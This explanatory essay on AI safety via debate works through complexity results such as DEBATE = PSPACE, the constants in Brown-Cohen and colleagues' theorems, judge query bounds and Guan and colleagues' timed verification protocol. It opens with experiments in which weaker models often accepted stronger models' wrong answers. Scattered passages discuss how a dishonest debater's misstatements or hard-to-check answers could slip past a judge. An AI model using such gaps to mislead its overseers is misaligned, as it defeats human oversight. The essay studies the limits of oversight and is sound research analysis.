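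No human took part in the experiments. One language model defended an answer and a weaker one questioned it, without the prescribed checks or the running score, so the theorems don't apply to the results. On 198 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged, and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 on the same exam, it accepted 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

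Zhang and colleagues state that the reliability of real people on such checks is untested, and that a human would need separate formalisation before counting as a polynomial-time verifier. They propose a study that would give participants the same total time either to review the whole claim once or to make a series of smaller checks. This could show which method works better on average, but it could not establish c, which has to hold at every point in the conversation, even against a model that gives accurate answers in a form that is harder to check.

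## Reading class equalities and asymptotic bounds as running costs

The term "polynomial time" describes a human judge poorly, and it also doesn't indicate what a debate would cost to run. The main results about debate are either equalities between classes of problems, such as DEBATE = PSPACE, or growth rates, such as a "constant" number of human judgements. The equalities don't give costs, and the growth rates omit the constant factor, which is about 20 million in Theorem 6.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Machine learning readers may mistake these results for cost estimates because papers in their field usually give costs in GPU hours or dollars.

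### Two lists of problems

In Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues, DEBATE is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some polynomial-time judge exists under whom optimal play in polynomially many steps gives the right answer. The theorem shows that DEBATE includes all of PSPACE. Conversely, a program can work out who should win a debate by going through every possible transcript in turn, reusing the same polynomial amount of memory, so every problem in DEBATE is also in PSPACE and the two classes are equal. Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer proved essentially the same equality in 1976, and theorists have used it since to find out how hard particular problems are.

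An equality between two complexity classes means that they contain the same problems. It doesn't compare the effort of solving those problems. For example, a judge can quickly follow a debate of 200 one-bit moves, but the program that replaces the debate has to go through 2²⁰⁰ transcripts, which is too many to finish in practice.

The debaters' effort doesn't count either, because Irving and colleagues allow their models "arbitrary computational power". This leaves out the hardest work in the debate, which is finding the winning moves.

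The judge's running time is limited, but only to a polynomial in the length of the question. Suppose a question is 1,000 bits long, about one sentence, and a program can answer it using n² bits of memory, or a million bits. In the halving debate behind Theorem 1, Alice states the entire contents of memory once per round, for up to a million rounds, so the transcript can reach 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes. If the program needs n³ bits of memory, the transcript can reach 125 petabytes. Both problems are in PSPACE, and the judge runs in polynomial time in both debates.

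A class also sorts problems by their hardest inputs. The simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems with linear constraints, takes exponentially many steps on some inputs that two mathematicians constructed in 1972. Companies kept using it because it is fast on the problems they have. Similarly, a developer can't tell from a problem's class whether the questions that come up in practice will be easy or hard for the debaters.

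Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". They conclude from them only that, in theory, the strength of the models and people's ability to train them, rather than the supervision, could limit what debate achieves.

### Whether PSPACE is larger than P

The idea that debate lets a weak judge decide more problems rests on an unproved belief. Every problem in P is in NP, every problem in NP is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Theorists proved in 1965 that P and EXP differ, so at least one of these classes is strictly larger than the one before it, but they don't know which.

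P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* (Quanta Magazine, December 2026). The claim that P differs from PSPACE is weaker, since it would follow from P differing from NP, but it also appears to be unproven. If P and PSPACE turned out to be equal, which almost no theorist expects, a polynomial-time judge could answer every question in PSPACE without any debaters.

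Irving and colleagues describe #P, the class of counting problems that includes the prime count, as smaller than PSPACE and print the symbol for strict containment, though nobody had proved this in 2018. If P and PSPACE were equal, counting problems would also be solvable in polynomial time and #P would be no smaller than PSPACE, so a proof of strict containment would also prove that P differs from PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly describe cross-examination as extending debate between unlimited debaters to NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. NEXP contains PSPACE, but nobody has proved that it is larger.

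This uncertainty doesn't affect results about the number of questions the judge asks, rather than the time taken. In the example of the million-clause contract with one bad clause, the judge needs almost a million fewer questions if an honest Bob can find the bad clause, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

Even a theoretical breakthrough about running time may not change how long computations take in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released preprints with AI-discovered proofs against the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle grows like cⁿ, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above 1. Guan and colleagues cite the preprints as a reason to be wary of oversight protocols that rely on unproved cryptographic assumptions.

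Disproving the hypothesis wouldn't settle P versus NP, because a running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still grow faster than every polynomial. It also wouldn't guarantee a usable solver. An algorithm that took 2^(1000n/log₂ n) steps would disprove the hypothesis, but it would be slower than trying all 2ⁿ combinations unless the puzzle had more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables.

### Twenty million ratings of one question

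Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems that each use a constant number of human judgements, but the two constants are very different. In Theorem 5.3, human judgement is deterministic, so the same question always gets the same answer. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step by asking a person at most one question. This matches the paper's introduction, where a rater sees "a small, fixed" number of sentences from a contract.

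Theorem 6.2 allows people to disagree, and the number of ratings needed is no longer small. If Bob disputes one of Alice's probabilities, the judge has to measure what share of people would answer yes. The protocol requires 192 × d² × log 100 ratings, where d is 150 × K, rounded up, and K is the stability number. The proof uses the natural logarithm, so log 100 is about 4.6. With K = 1, d² is 22,500, and the judge needs about 19.9 million ratings of a single question. At one minute each, that is about 166 years of full-time work.

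The number of ratings is constant in the sense that it doesn't depend on the length of the task. The judge needs the same 19.9 million ratings for a task of ten steps as for one of ten billion. But doubling K quadruples the number. If a task asks people 99 yes-or-no questions and goes with the majority, K can be as high as about 8, because when people are evenly split on each question, raising the chance of a yes on every question by one percentage point raises the chance of a yes majority by about eight points. The formula then gives about 1.3 billion ratings to settle a debate about this task.

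The judge needs so many ratings because it has to detect even slight misstatements. With K = 1, the proof needs the measured share to be accurate to within 1/1,200, or a twelfth of a percentage point. By comparison, an opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Exposing a crude lie takes far fewer ratings. If Alice claims 75% and the true share is 30%, about 40 ratings are enough to tell the two apart with 2% error.

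These figures are upper bounds from a proof that uses convenient constants, not measurements, and a reader can lower them a great deal without changing the protocol's structure. Replacing the paper's inequality for sampling error with Hoeffding's cuts the number of ratings by a factor of six. Setting d = 150K is also stricter than necessary. It makes the soundness bound exactly 2/5 and keeps the completeness bound above 3/5, but Definition 4.1 only requires the two to lie on either side of 1/2. With d = 18 and K = 1, the same proof still gives completeness above 0.55 and soundness error below 0.45.

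| Version of the calculation, K = 1 | Bounds on c and s | Ratings if Bob disputes a step | Ratings for a final error of 1%, if Bob disputes a step in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 3/5 and 2/5 | 19.9 million | 4.6 billion in 231 runs |
| With Hoeffding's inequality | 3/5 and 2/5 | 3.3 million | 766 million in 231 runs |
| With Hoeffding's inequality and d = 18 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 48,000 | 44 million in 922 runs |

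The weaker guarantee needs fewer human ratings even after the extra repetitions. The last column also overestimates the number of ratings, because a debate needs none if Bob lets it run to the end, and an honest Bob rarely stops an honest Alice.

Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced the Lean proof on a chat forum for Lean users. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether its "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" were marks out of five. Irving answered that they were probabilities of success and that the only important thing was that they exceeded 1/2. The announcement had evidently given soundness as the honest Bob's chance of winning, whereas the paper gives the soundness error, 2/5.

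The figure of 20 million also comes from the paper, and the computer-checked theorem has different constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the formula when they published the paper at a machine learning conference in 2024. Readers who need the checked number can look in the Lean project, which according to Reservoir has a separate file on the number of queries each player makes.

With the printed constants, debate saves human judgement only on enormous tasks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the savings are non-trivial when K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, which is correct as a growth rate. But for a task of a billion human judgements, debate needs fewer judgements than doing the whole task by hand only if K is below about 7. For a task with a single judgement, asking one randomly chosen rater is better than running the protocol. The rater accepts a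 true claim with probability above 2/3 and a false one with probability below 1/3, which is better than the theorem's bounds and needs only one rating.

The honest debaters also need a lot of compute. At every step, each one draws 192 × d² × log(100T) samples of the human answer, where T is the number of steps. With K = 1 and 10,000 steps, that is about 60 million samples per step and 600 billion in all. The debaters predict what people would say, so no person has to answer. A language model could instead state a probability in one call, but its estimate would have to be accurate to within a twelfth of a percentage point on any question that came up.

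### Forty-three bits and a trillion gates

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and four others, February 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the minimum number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict. The definition doesn't limit the length of the transcript or the debaters' computing time.

The simplest bound applies to any answer that a circuit can compute. A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. If the circuit has s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits:

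1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her values or names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the name of that gate, Alice's value for it and her values for its two inputs. If her value is wrong, Bob wins. Bob also wins if he points to the final gate and Alice has written the answer that he defends. Otherwise Alice wins.

In a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, about 1.1 trillion, naming one gate takes 40 bits, and the judge reads 43 bits in total. Doubling the circuit adds one bit. But Alice has to write down 1.1 trillion values, which fill 137 gigabytes, and Bob has to find the wrong one, which in general means evaluating the whole circuit himself. This takes 18 minutes on a computer that handles a billion gates a second. If evaluating each gate took a one-second call to a language model, it would take almost 35,000 years of computing.

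The count of 43 bits also leaves out the circuit's description, which the judge needs in order to know what kind of gate it is checking and where the gate's inputs come from. An arbitrary circuit of this size takes at least 80 bits per gate to describe, or about 11 terabytes in total. The judge can look up one entry quickly, but somebody has to store the description and make sure that it describes the right circuit.

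The paper also gives a protocol in which the debaters write very little. They start at the circuit's final gate and take turns naming which of a gate's two inputs supports their side, until they reach an input bit. The number of steps is the circuit's depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output. On a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, Alice and Bob together write about 1,000 bits, and the judge reads all of them. In the protocol where Alice writes everything down, she writes a million bits and the judge reads 23. The debaters in the shorter protocol still have to know the true values along the way.

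The paper's main theorem, another class equality, is that the problems a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the solver also receives a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the input's length but not its content. To let the judge read so few bits, the debaters first hold a long PSPACE debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the calculation the judge would have made on the transcript, and Bob points to a mistake in it.

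The hint need not be computable, so PSPACE/poly contains problems that no program can solve. One is deciding, given a string of n ones, whether the nth program on a standard list ever halts. A one-bit hint for each length gives the answer. An equality with such a class is an even weaker guide to what anyone could build than DEBATE = PSPACE is.

The notation O(log n) hides a constant factor, which the paper's conclusion omits when it states that inputs of a million bits need only "around 20 queries" however complex the problem is. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, but the proof gives the logarithm of the size of the judge's calculation, plus 3, and that size can grow like any power of n. If it grows like n³, the logarithm is three times as large.

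| Gates in the judge's calculation, for n = 1,000,000 | Bits the judge reads | Values Alice writes for that calculation |
|---|---|---|
| n | 23 | a million |
| n² | 43 | a trillion |
| n³ | 63 | 10¹⁸ |
| n¹⁰ | 203 | 10⁶⁰ |

The mistake barely matters for the judge, who can read even 203 bits quickly, but the exponent greatly increases the debaters' work. In the last row, Alice would have to write more values than there are atoms in the Earth.

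If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the minimum number of bits a judge must read is on the order of 20. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one after seeing the previous ones, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. The judge must be able to reach all million input bits, so ℓ has to be at least 20. Letting the judge toss coins and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum only to 17.

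The paper uses the number of bits read to measure the amount of human oversight needed. But 40 of the 43 bits read in the protocol only give the address of a gate, and the check is one logical operation on the other three. The protocol never asks a person anything. The paper lists as open problems how queries to human values would affect the count, and what happens when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model. The second problem is also serious for a human judge, because the main theorem needs Alice to write out the judge's calculation gate by gate, and no one has such a circuit for a person.

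### A protocol with measured costs

Guan and colleagues gave formulas and also timed their single-prover protocol, which lets the verifier rewind a model to an earlier state. They tested it on computations that run a small digit classifier on many partial views of an image and take the majority answer, and compared its running time with that of doing the computation directly.

| Classifier calls in the computation | Questions the verifier asks the classifier | Time to do the computation directly | Verifier's time, as a multiple of direct | Prover's time, as a multiple of direct |
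|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 | 117 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 | 61 |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 | 59 |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 | 59 |

The number of questions the verifier asks stays constant, as the theorem predicts, while the computation grows by a factor of about 260,000. But on small computations, the protocol takes thousands of times longer than running the computation directly. It starts to save the verifier time at about seven million calls, and the prover always does at least about 59 times the work of running the computation directly.

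These times depend on an unusually fast oracle. Guan and colleagues computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each call was only a table lookup. If each call were a one-minute human judgement, the largest computation would take one person 128 years without a break, and the verifier's 80 questions would take 80 minutes. Guan and colleagues regard the number of questions, not the time, as the measure that carries over to such settings.

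They acknowledge the test's limits. They chose the 50 images so that the result would tolerate wrong answers to at least one question in eight at the smallest size, and they point out that other tasks may not be so tolerant. The views were random, whereas the debaters in the 2018 experiment chose which pixels to show. With a plain majority, the verifier could have done without the prover, because a random sample of about as many views would have given the answer. The protocol is useful only when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to decide what to ask next, and these computations did neither. The timings also leave out saving and restoring the prover's state, although with a real model each restoration means copying that state.

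The number of questions depends mostly on the tolerance for wrong answers, which here is about three in ten. If a result tolerated errors in only 1% of answers, the same formula would give about 2,830 questions instead of 76. The number still wouldn't grow with the computation, but people would have to do 37 times as much work.

The implementation also departs from the theorem it illustrates. In the theorem, the prover's time grows linearly with the size of the computation, but this relies on a recent way of encoding data that is so far only a theoretical result. The fastest proof systems in practice use an encoding whose running time grows slightly faster than linearly, and Guan and colleagues built theirs from such a system. Their verifier's time grows with the square root of the computation's size, whereas the theorem's verifier time grows much more slowly. They chose the worse growth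 rates to get better performance at sizes that people can run.

### What growth rates are good for

Growth rates still help a designer choose between protocols, often clearly enough that hidden constants don't matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a protocol with cross-examination, in which Alice writes out the whole computation, and one without it, in which she states the contents of the memory at successive midpoints. In both, the honest debaters' work grows only slightly faster than the computation. The judge's reading is proportional to the length of a single question with cross-examination, and to the size of the memory without it. For a task with a gigabyte of memory and one-page questions, cross-examination cuts the judge's reading by a factor of roughly 300,000. Even if the constants favoured the midpoint protocol by a factor of 100, the designer should still choose cross-examination.

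Brown-Cohen and Irving intended this use. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, they write that their models are for reasoning productively about different designs for debate, to gain confidence that a protocol will produce the intended behaviour.

A formula also shows which quantity is worth improving. In Theorem 6.2, the number of ratings grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the task. Rewriting the instructions so that K falls from 8 to 4 therefore cuts the ratings to a quarter, but halving the task's length doesn't reduce them. This holds whatever the constants are, as does the prediction that a fixed number of ratings will eventually be smaller than one that grows with task length. The task length at which that happens depends on the constants. For Theorem 6.2, they could mean 48,000 ratings or 20 million, and that difference determines whether real projects could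 reach that length.

Impossibility results can keep a designer from searching for a protocol that cannot exist. No protocol or hardware will let a single prover efficiently convince a verifier about every computation that consults a black box, so a developer who wants to do without Bob has to restrict the tasks. According to Guan and colleagues, this holds even if the protocol only has to withstand cheating provers with limited computing power. The minimum of about 20 bits that the judge must read for a million-bit input is equally firm, and known protocols already come close to it, so there is little to gain by reducing the judge's reading further.

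Far fewer such limits have been proved for time than for questions. A proof that a particular problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits of reading would imply that circuits for the problem need at least 8n gates. As of February 2026, the best proven lower bound for a specific problem in NP was about 5n gates, or five million for a million-bit input. Theorists believe that many problems in NP need astronomically large circuits, but they cannot yet prove this for any of them.

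An impossibility result is also about the worst case as computations grow without limit, so it may not rule anything out at the size a developer cares about. One prover can't efficiently convince a verifier that all million clauses of a contract are acceptable, but if the contract has only 50 clauses, the verifier can ask a lawyer about each one and doesn't need the prover.
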